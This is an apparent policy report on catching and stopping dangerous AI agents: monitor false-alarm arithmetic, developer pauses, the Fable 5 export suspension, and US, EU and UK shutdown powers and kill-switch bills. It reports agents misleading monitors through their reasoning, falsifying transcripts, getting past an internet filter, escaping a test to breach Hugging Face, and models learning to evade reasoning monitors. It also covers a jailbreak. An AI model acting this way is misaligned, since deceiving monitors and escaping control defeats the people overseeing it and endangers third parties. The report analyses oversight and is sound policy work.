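Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching dangerous behaviour. Anthropic tested new offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning, on the records of its three main incidents. They caught two and missed the worst, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's reasoning had misled the monitor. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a secondary account, reports that a monitor flagged 1 per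 cent of actions when it read the reasoning and about 50 per cent when it did not. It therefore seems sensible to run a second monitor that sees only the actions.

Models also do not write down everything that influences them, and training can make this worse. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that avoids being flagged while behaving as before. Anthropic says it modified its training classifier to avoid encouraging such evasion. Even so, according to thezvi, the company's August risk report disclosed that training had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

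The records may also be inaccurate. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Both could be true if the monitors use a separate record, but METR's investigation did not extend to confirming OpenAI's account.

### A thousand false alarms

Even a very good monitor produces mostly false alarms when real danger is rare. Suppose that one session in a million is dangerous, and that a monitor catches 90 per cent of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million sessions it will raise, on average, 0.9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is

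0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1 per cent.

Now let a second monitor of the same quality check every alarm independently. It wrongly confirms 0.1 per cent of the 1,000 false alarms, which leaves one. It confirms 90 per cent of the real ones, which leaves 0.81. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real rises to

0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 1) ≈ 45 per cent.

Adding the second monitor to the first raises the share of dangerous sessions missed from 10 per cent to 19 per cent.

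Without the second check, people would have to sort through the alarms. Anthropic's researchers manually reviewed around 50 cases a week, and at that pace 1,000 alarms would take 20 weeks. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is not easy to achieve either. Anthropic's monitors flagged between 0.3 and 1.2 per cent of internal traffic, and nearly all of the flagged traffic was presumably harmless. Its second stage removed 95 per cent of one monitor's flags, while the second check in the example removes 99.9 per cent of false alarms.

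The calculation also depends heavily on the monitors making independent errors. Two monitors that read the same misleading reasoning will tend to make the same mistake, and if they always agree, adding the second leaves the figure at 0.1 per cent. A better pair would combine different kinds of signal, such as written reasoning and the use of credentials. Hugging Face's system caught the July intrusion by correlating signals, though a capable agent that gets into the monitoring tools could corrupt several signals at once.

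One in a million is only an illustration, and the real rate varies enormously with what the agents are doing. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, it found no further incidents of similar severity, so the whole collection contained seven such runs, or one in 69 million. The 141,000 cyber-test transcripts that it searched first contained six, or about one in 23,500. The rate was far higher in OpenAI's July tests. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 1,200 of them, more than one in 100, used the unauthorised message board.

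The same hypothetical monitor performs very differently at these rates.

| Dangerous sessions | Chance that an alarm is real, one monitor | With a second independent monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 45% |
| 1 in 23,500 | 4% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | over 99.9% |

Automatic shutdown therefore makes most sense for high-risk tests, where an alarm is likely to be real and a pause inconveniences only a few researchers. OpenAI's plan to end tests when nobody responds to an alert suits these conditions. A large attack also gives a monitor many chances to detect it. A monitor that caught only a tenth of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would still have raised about 70 alarms, all from the same set of tests.

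Letting one alarm shut down a public service makes much less sense. If only one session in a million is dangerous, the service would go down about a thousand times for every real threat the monitor caught, and each mistake would affect everyone who relies on it. A single alarm could instead block the action or pause that session, while stopping the whole model would require several alarms from different kinds of signal, or a person's decision. This check takes time, but half an hour would have fitted easily into the 13 hours that the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed to spread through its clusters. If an agent could do the same in ten minutes, there would be no time for the check, and the developer would have to choose between more false shutdowns and a slower response.

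## Who can stop an AI system today?

A developer can usually stop its own model faster than anyone else. A government has to find a law that covers the case, and most of the available laws were written for wars, shortages and unsafe products. In 2026 developers halted some of their own work, and a US government order led to the withdrawal of two frontier models.

### What developers have stopped

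In the months after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work they considered risky. Much of it was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored automatically, and the model is adjusted to make successful behaviour more likely.

| Made public (2026) | What the company stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
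| 18 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| 25 September | OpenAI: training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |

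OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Press accounts differ on what prompted OpenAI's September pause. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

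The shelved release is the most impressive of these stops because OpenAI gave up a planned product launch over a fault that its own tests had found. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in those tests. The August pauses probably set OpenAI back less, since it began rolling out its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after restarting the large training run.

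A company may announce that it has stopped an AI system, but outsiders rarely learn when it decides not to stop one. OpenAI's decision to let a test continue on 27 June became public only because the same series of tests led to the Hugging Face breach.

### What developers have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. The promises were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

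Anthropic had also pledged in its own safety framework to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition is defensible, because a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But it also releases Anthropic from pausing in a close race, when it would be under most pressure to continue.

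Anthropic still paused some of its training that summer, even after dropping the pledge. But without a pledge, outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether a company should have stopped or whether it resumed too early.

The pauses of 2026 are good evidence that these two developers can halt expensive work and sometimes will after a serious incident. They are much weaker evidence that a developer would pause if it expected a rival to overtake it or doubted there was any danger. As far as the reports show, none of the pauses involved withdrawing a model that customers were already using. Anthropic did withdraw one in June 2026, but under a government order.

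### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, one of its most advanced models, to the public only days earlier. Mythos 5, available to fewer customers, was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It disabled both models for all customers the same day.

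The Commerce Department decided that foreign nationals should lose access, and Anthropic decided to cut off everyone else as well. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying. Sorting customers by nationality would have been difficult because many people reach a model through other companies' software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the restriction could also cover such indirect use, including requests from autonomous agents.

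The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that affected Fable 5. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that the jailbreak was found by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back, but its account suggests that the government acted on a fairly narrow finding.

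The suspension of Fable 5 lasted about 18 days. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reported that in late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that it says defeats the Amazon technique about 99 per cent of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing unit, had evaluated both the old and new protections.

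According to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised to look for security risks in the models and address them, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity. Even so, it was unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, particularly on access by foreign nationals, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

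This case shows that a US agency can get a frontier model withdrawn within hours. Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. But the case was easy because Anthropic was willing to comply and could disable access to the models itself. Officials feared misuse by people, and the models were not resisting.

The directive also restricted who could use the models but did not prohibit running them. As Anthropic described the order, American staff could have kept an agent running inside the company without breaking it. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) identifies another gap in export rules, which is that they generally do not cover software its maker has published without restriction. That would probably include openly published weights.

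The government can sometimes limit the release of an AI system without an order. Axios reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers after officials asked it to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but disliked the government choosing his customers. A request is quick and needs no statute, but the company can refuse it.

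### Why US officials could not quickly cut the power

Export controls cannot be used to shut down a data centre. Colgan and colleagues looked for a lawful way to do so by cutting off its electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly. As Heatmap News explains, the rules for the grid do not provide for disconnecting an industrial facility suddenly and urgently. Their drafters did not imagine that activity inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away.

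US law does contain broad emergency powers. Four of them come closest, and none fits well.

| Law | What it allows | Why it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking transactions and property in a declared emergency | The threat must come at least substantially from abroad, and the property must involve a foreign interest |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Closing or taking over radio stations and certain electronic devices in an emergency | It is uncertain whether servers count as such devices |
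| Defense Production Act, Title I | Putting government contracts first, and allocating materials, services and facilities | Governments have mainly used it to get goods produced and delivered |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Temporary orders to generate, deliver or transmit electricity in an emergency | Its purpose is to keep electricity flowing to customers |

The economic power is very wide once officials can show a foreign connection. Mondaq's *Executive Order Declares National Emergency To Secure U.S. Bulk-Power System* describes an order of August 2026 that relies on it. The Department of Energy can now block purchases of foreign-produced grid equipment it considers dangerous, and can require owners to isolate or remove equipment already installed. Officials would have much less basis for using the power against an American firm running an American model in an American data centre.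 They might find a foreign connection if the agent had rented machines abroad, but they would first have to discover the rental.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act looks most like a real shutdown power, because it allows the government to seize or close equipment. Congress wrote it with radio in mind, but Bullock and colleagues think it might extend to computers and servers. They consider the government unlikely to use it to oversee AI. A neighbouring provision covers wired networks, but only in war or under threat of war.

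The Defense Production Act could in theory do more. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the government could use it to order a company to put other work ahead of a dangerous model, or to allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet its conditions. They say this would be a more aggressive use of the law than any before. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used the Act's priority powers to speed up the supply of masks, ventilators and vaccine materials. LawAI, which published their survey, describes the broader powers to allocate goods and compel contracts as largely untested.

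The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026) relays an account of a meeting on 24 February at which the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with the Act. Hegseth said he would invoke it unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. He wanted to secure the military's use of the company's technology, not to stop a model. If courts accepted such a use of the Act, a government could also try to keep a model in service when its developer wanted to withdraw it.

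Recent uses of emergency electricity powers also aimed to maintain the power supply. Klass and Owen (2026) recount in *The President and the Power Grid* that the Department of Energy has used these powers to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants, although Congress designed them for wars and sudden emergencies. An October 2026 order comes closer to a disconnection, though the computers would keep running. It lets a distributor move large customers onto backup power if necessary to prevent blackouts, according to Combs (2026) in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*.

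The coal-plant orders suggest one qualification to Colgan and colleagues' conclusion. An administration that already reads its emergency powers broadly might order a disconnection first and defend it in court later. The utility would then have to decide whether to obey a possibly unlawful order and cut off a customer that could sue. Some utilities would probably comply at once, but a safeguard that depends on this is not reliable.

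Colgan and colleagues think that going to court is the realistic option if the companies involved will not act voluntarily. A federal judge can act quickly by issuing a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, if the applicant shows that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it.

Preparing the case may take longer than the hearing. To stop the system in the leased hall, government lawyers would need a legal claim against a particular company, evidence that its agent was causing the harm, and the location of the machines. The company's logs would be misleading, so the evidence would have to come from hospitals and utilities that may not know which system attacked them. If the lawyers had all three, they would do better to seek an order against the data-centre operator than against the utility supplying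 it.

### The European Commission's power to recall a model

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. The Act defines withdrawing an AI system as preventing its further supply, while recalling one can include disabling a system that customers already use.

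The power is stronger than the word "request" suggests, because a provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, the percentage would be the larger amount.

A full case would go through several stages.

1. The Commission asks the provider for documents and information. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientific experts can draw its attention to a model.
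2. If the information is insufficient, or the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It consults a board of member states first.
3. It may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case.
4. Otherwise it requests a measure, which may be a restriction, withdrawal or recall. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides.
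5. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can begin proceedings for a fine.

The Act sets no overall deadline, and a case that went through every stage could easily take months. In an emergency, a decision within days seems legally possible, because the Commission can postpone the provider's hearing until after the decision if the matter is too urgent to wait, and Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before a restriction or recall. But the Commission would still need evidence, and the provider could challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

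The Commission's power is also limited to the EU market, which makes it better suited to restricting a dangerous product than to stopping an agent that has already escaped. A provider could withdraw its model from European customers and keep running it in Virginia for everyone else. The power would also do little about models in internal testing, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were.

### What UK emergency law allows

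The UK has no comparable power to recall an AI model. Ministers would have to rely on general emergency law, chiefly Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It applies when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or when war or terrorism threatens the country's security. Disruption to energy supplies, communications or health services can count as a threat to human welfare, so Part 2 would probably apply if an AI agent were disabling British hospitals.

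The government can then make temporary regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including requisitioning or destroying property. The regulations could plausibly require a data-centre operator to switch off a hall, or a carrier to disconnect it. The monarch normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if involving the monarch would cause serious delay. They lapse seven days after the government lays them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones.

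On paper, these powers are faster and broader than anything available to US officials. But ministers can use them only if the need is urgent, existing law is inadequate or too slow, and the measures are proportionate. Ministers did not use them even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and might hesitate to do so for the first time over an ambiguous alarm from a data centre. The threat must also be to the UK, so ministers would struggle to meet the test if an agent in a British data centre were attacking only foreign hospitals. They would also have no power over a data centre in Texas.

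### Who would coordinate a response?

A shutdown could require the developer, the data-centre operator, several government departments and a court to act within hours of each other. There is no clear threshold for declaring an emergency, so these parties might not agree that one had begun. In their RAND study, Somani and colleagues recommend that governments help protect model weights, and that governments and developers build stronger safety cultures. Both measures would help before an emergency, but during one the United States would probably use its existing arrangements for cyberattacks.

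The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the national coordinator for those. In a national cyber emergency, the government also convenes a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, an informal forum for the agencies involved. But CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* warns that CISA has no clear authority to direct other parts of government in a crisis. In the leased hall example, CISA could bring together the agencies helping the hospitals and utilities, but it could not order the Justice Department to go to court or the Energy Department to act on the grid.

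Planning specifically for AI is at an early stage. The federal AI Action Plan tasks the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, with adding AI to the standards and practices of incident-response teams. In a May presentation, Raunak and Cihon (2026), who work there, were still outlining the problem. The Future Society, a policy organisation, says no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. It also says no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them, which would make it hard to decide whom to call.

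A serious case would probably go to the White House. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise in which participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council and recommended a US response. The real committee includes cabinet members, who could settle a dispute between departments. But it would have to meet first, and a breach like the one at Hugging Face can spread within hours.

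Gruetzemacher criticises research on loss of control for focusing almost entirely on prevention. He distinguishes catastrophes in which people could regain control by accepting extreme losses from those in which they could not regain it. Better coordination would help in the first kind. For the second, he wants governments to invest in resilience now by reducing the number of systems that an AI could attack.

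## What shutdown powers have been proposed?

Legislators were writing laws for shutting down AI systems well before the breaches of 2026. The main precedent is California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024. It applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build the capability for a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training and every copy or modified version of the model that the developer controlled. Companies renting out very large computing clusters would have needed a similar means of stopping their customers' models.

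SB 1047 left the decision to shut down a model with its developer, which had to state in advance when it would do so. State officials could sue a company that broke the law, but the bill did not let them order a shutdown themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of the settings in which people used them. Most of the 2026 proposals go further and let a government official order the shutdown.

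### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's bill, H.R. 9917, would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. CISA already coordinates the US response to cyberattacks, but it cannot now order a company to stop an AI system.

The US House of Representatives text of the bill applies only to companies that operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, offer that technology to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that provide such systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

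The revenue condition excludes a well-funded newcomer that has trained a dangerous model but sold little. The condition is also ambiguous about whether the $500 million must come from a single system. If so, a new flagship model would be exempt in the year of its release because it earned nothing the year before. The sponsors presumably meant a company's revenue from all its large systems. Homeland Security could clarify this, since the bill requires it to update the definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that.

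The bill would probably not cover the agent in the leased hall either. The agent's developer might be large enough for the bill to apply, but it has no control over the modified agent. The mid-sized firm running the agent would have too little revenue to be covered, and the bill puts no duty on a data-centre operator that only rents out space.

The Secretary can issue an order only after a "covered incident", which must happen outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

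- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, an intention or an action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, such as a system changing its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission.

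Only the clause on deaths and damage requires any harm. The Secretary could therefore act on an early sign, such as an agent hiding what it has done, when a shutdown would do the most good. But covered incidents might be quite common. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated after the Hugging Face breach, and similar behaviour in a commercial product would plausibly count as concealment. The main restraint is that the Secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which for a minor concealment might mean suspending one account.

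The incident must also have happened already. A credible warning that a system is about to escape would not be enough unless the system had already done something on the list.

### What a company would have to build and do

The bill requires ways to stop a system, ranging from suspending single accounts to shutting it down altogether. When Homeland Security writes the detailed rules, it must also consider gentler steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill calls this a "deployment-corrections framework", a term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023 for much the same measures. The department must also consider whether a step could disrupt critical infrastructure.

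Two omissions weaken the requirement. The bill does not oblige a company to rehearse a shutdown or prove that it works, and its list of capabilities does not mention halting a training run, though SB 1047's list did. Thierer of the R Street Institute warns in Reason of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal standard and do no more. A company that built a shutdown switch but never tested it would be an example.

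After receiving an order, a company would also have to preserve the system's weights and telemetry (the data recorded while it ran), tell operators and users how the order affects them, and confirm to the department that it has complied, all as soon as practicable. Preserving the weights lets investigators study the system and lets the company restart it if the order was a mistake, but it also leaves a copy that someone could steal.

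CISA would then check the company's confirmation through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. OpenAI's experience in July suggests that such checks are worthwhile, because its staff found another saved version to shut down after reporting that the whole model family had been stopped.

A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to reply, and no reply counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order has no expiry date, so if the company loses its appeals, the government has no deadline for justifying the shutdown again.

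Fines can reach $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general rules and $20 million a day for defying an order. The higher fine could be roughly 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company the bill covers, which has $500 million in annual revenue, but about 15 per cent of daily revenue for a company with $50 billion a year. A very large developer could afford to defy an order for a while, especially as the department must hold a hearing before it imposes the fine. The department could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

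The bill does little for public transparency. It makes the non-public information that companies submit exempt from freedom-of-information laws, so the public might not learn of an incident even though officials would.

### Would the bill have applied to the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but it might not have applied to that breach. Broadband Breakfast gives two reasons. The bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, and the breach began in one of OpenAI's own tests. The bill is also aimed at systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the model involved.

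The testing gap is the more serious of the two. The bill defines red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, as taking place in a controlled environment. Agents running their own code on Hugging Face's machines had clearly left any controlled environment, so government lawyers could argue that the exclusion no longer protected OpenAI. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, so OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on its test when they broke in. Both readings seem reasonable, and a court would be unlikely to rule before the emergency was over.

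The gap for unreleased models may be smaller than it looks. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that the breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as "a more capable pre-release model", which implies that OpenAI had already released Sol. Under the text, a company is covered only if it offers technology to others, but whether a system is covered depends only on its development cost. A developer that qualifies through its public products might therefore be responsible for its unreleased models too.

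If the bill had applied, OpenAI would still have had 15 days to report. If those days had started on 27 June, when its responders learned that agents were using the package store as a route into the network, the report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the intrusion at Hugging Face. If they had started on 5 July, when the responders found that agents had taken over the store, it would have been due on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. Hugging Face went public on 16 July but did not know whose model had attacked it, so Homeland Security would not have known which company should receive an order. By the time OpenAI connected the two incidents, it was already stopping its tests.

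The emergency order would therefore probably have changed very little. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability might have done more, because a developer that can shut down a model on demand has to know where every copy is running.

The testing exclusion is useful because developers deliberately provoke deception in tests, and having to report every instance would overwhelm the department. Congress could keep the exclusion for behaviour that stays inside the test environment but end it once a system reaches anyone else's machines.

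### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, avoids both gaps. It lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. An order could reach a model in training or in an internal test, and Section 8 has no exclusion for testing. It also has no revenue condition, and applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The rest of the bill, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, mostly concerns disclosure and audits.

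The trigger is much harder to meet. The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

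| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A covered incident that has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Duration | No expiry date | Up to 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable |
| Review by the department | Request within 48 hours, answer within 5 days | Request for a hearing within 10 days, decision within 30 |
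| Review by a court | Petition within 60 days of the order | Generally only after a final order |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |

The Hugging Face agents were carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the Secretary would also have had to find that they threatened a billion dollars of damage or dozens of serious injuries, which is difficult to show when the agents were mainly trying to find out how a test's scorer worked. That finding would be easier to make for the agent in the leased hall, because that agent is inside the networks of hospitals and utilities.

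In an emergency, the Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too immediate. To extend the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding that states its factual basis and issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force.

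These deadlines are tight. A developer that requests a hearing on day 10 could get its decision as late as day 40, which leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order. A developer that requests one on day 1 should have a decision by day 31, and the provisional order lapses within a week of that decision. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

During this period the courts can hear only constitutional claims against the order. A developer could lose the use of its main model for six weeks before it can bring an ordinary legal challenge. Its only other recourse in that time is a hearing run by the department that issued the order, although the Secretary has to prove the case there. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a company can go to court at once, but the order never expires. Neither arrangement is obviously better, though the FRONTIER Act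 at least requires the government to make a new finding every 90 days.

Unless it states otherwise, an order under section 8 also covers modified versions of the model. Besides the developer, it binds anyone who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer in the suspended activity. This could include the firm in the leased hall, and might include the data-centre operator if a court agreed that continuing to power the racks counts as participation. Once the Attorney General shows that someone has violated an order or is about to, the court must issue an injunction, without the usual proof of irreparable harm.

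The Secretary would still have to learn of the danger. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a licensed outside auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. That is quick for an auditor but slow compared with the agents at Hugging Face, which spread through several clusters in less than 13 hours. Section 8 also lacks Lieu's requirement to build a shutdown capability, so a developer could receive a valid order and not know how to carry it out quickly.

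Another clause would limit officials' existing powers by making section 8 the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under this clause, the Commerce Department's June directive on Claude Fable 5 would have been unenforceable if the department had justified it on that ground. An administration could get around the clause by giving a different reason, such as the need to keep a technology from foreigners.

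The clause also conflicts with Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act. The clause lets another law serve as the basis for such a restriction only if that law expressly refers to section 8, and Lieu's bill does not. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer could contest a Homeland Security order by arguing that it really rested on an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence to either bill.

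### The AI Emergency Button Act and the state of the US bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require any company selling an advanced AI model in the United States to equip it with a kill switch, but the company would decide whether to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked the request.

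Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad requirement. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He suggested a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy refused, saying another study would cause more delay. Paul's worry about scope is fair, but a cost threshold like the one in Lieu's bill would largely resolve it. His objection is also weak evidence of how the full Senate would have voted.

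A different weakness, shared by Kennedy's design and SB 1047, is that a shutdown switch helps only if the company decides to use it. On 27 June, OpenAI chose to let its cyber test continue.

None of the US bills was close to becoming law at the start of December 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that the Senate had three AI bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them. In the House, the AI Kill Switch Act was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before its term ended on 3 January, after which the sponsors would have to introduce it again. His position was improving, because House Democrats had elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November and were due to take control of the House in January.

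The FRONTIER Act had run into a dispute over state law. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that stops states from going beyond federal standards. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws, but the revised bill text had not been published when Broadband Breakfast reported on the outline a week later. The original text does not bar states from regulating shutdown capabilities, so even under it California could apparently try SB 1047's clause again.

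### The British proposal to switch off data centres

The US bills apply to companies that develop or offer AI. A British proposal from spring 2026 would also have applied directly to data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled it as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on the security of essential services. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would have allowed "last-resort powers" for a minister to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems they use or deploy, in an "AI security or operational emergency".

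Under the proposal described in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would give an operator as much notice as possible before using the power, and the operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. After an incident, the operator would have to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before resuming operations.

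The equipment and the exercises are the most valuable parts of this proposal. A switch between the backup power and the computers would stop the machines, which a disconnection by the utility would not, and regular exercises would show whether the switch worked. This proposal would also suit the leased hall best if the hall were in Britain, because a minister could go straight to the operator, whatever the size of the firm running the agent and whoever had modified the model.

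The amendment also had weaknesses. It would only have allowed ministers to create the powers through later regulations, so passing it would not in itself have given anyone the power to shut anything down. It defined an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations, which covers far more than frontier models. Notice and a court challenge would both take time, although "as much notice as possible" could mean very little in an emergency.

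The campaign group Control AI and eleven MPs, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman, backed the amendment. The Commons debated the bill on 16 June and rejected another amendment, on digital sovereignty, by 255 votes to 77, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. The bill went to the House of Lords without Sobel's clause.

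Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea there in early September, and the government rejected it on 11 September. Its spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in the UK would not prevent their development or misuse elsewhere. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) also reports that the government considered companies responsible for the safety of their products and was exploring whether the most serious risks needed further targeted measures.

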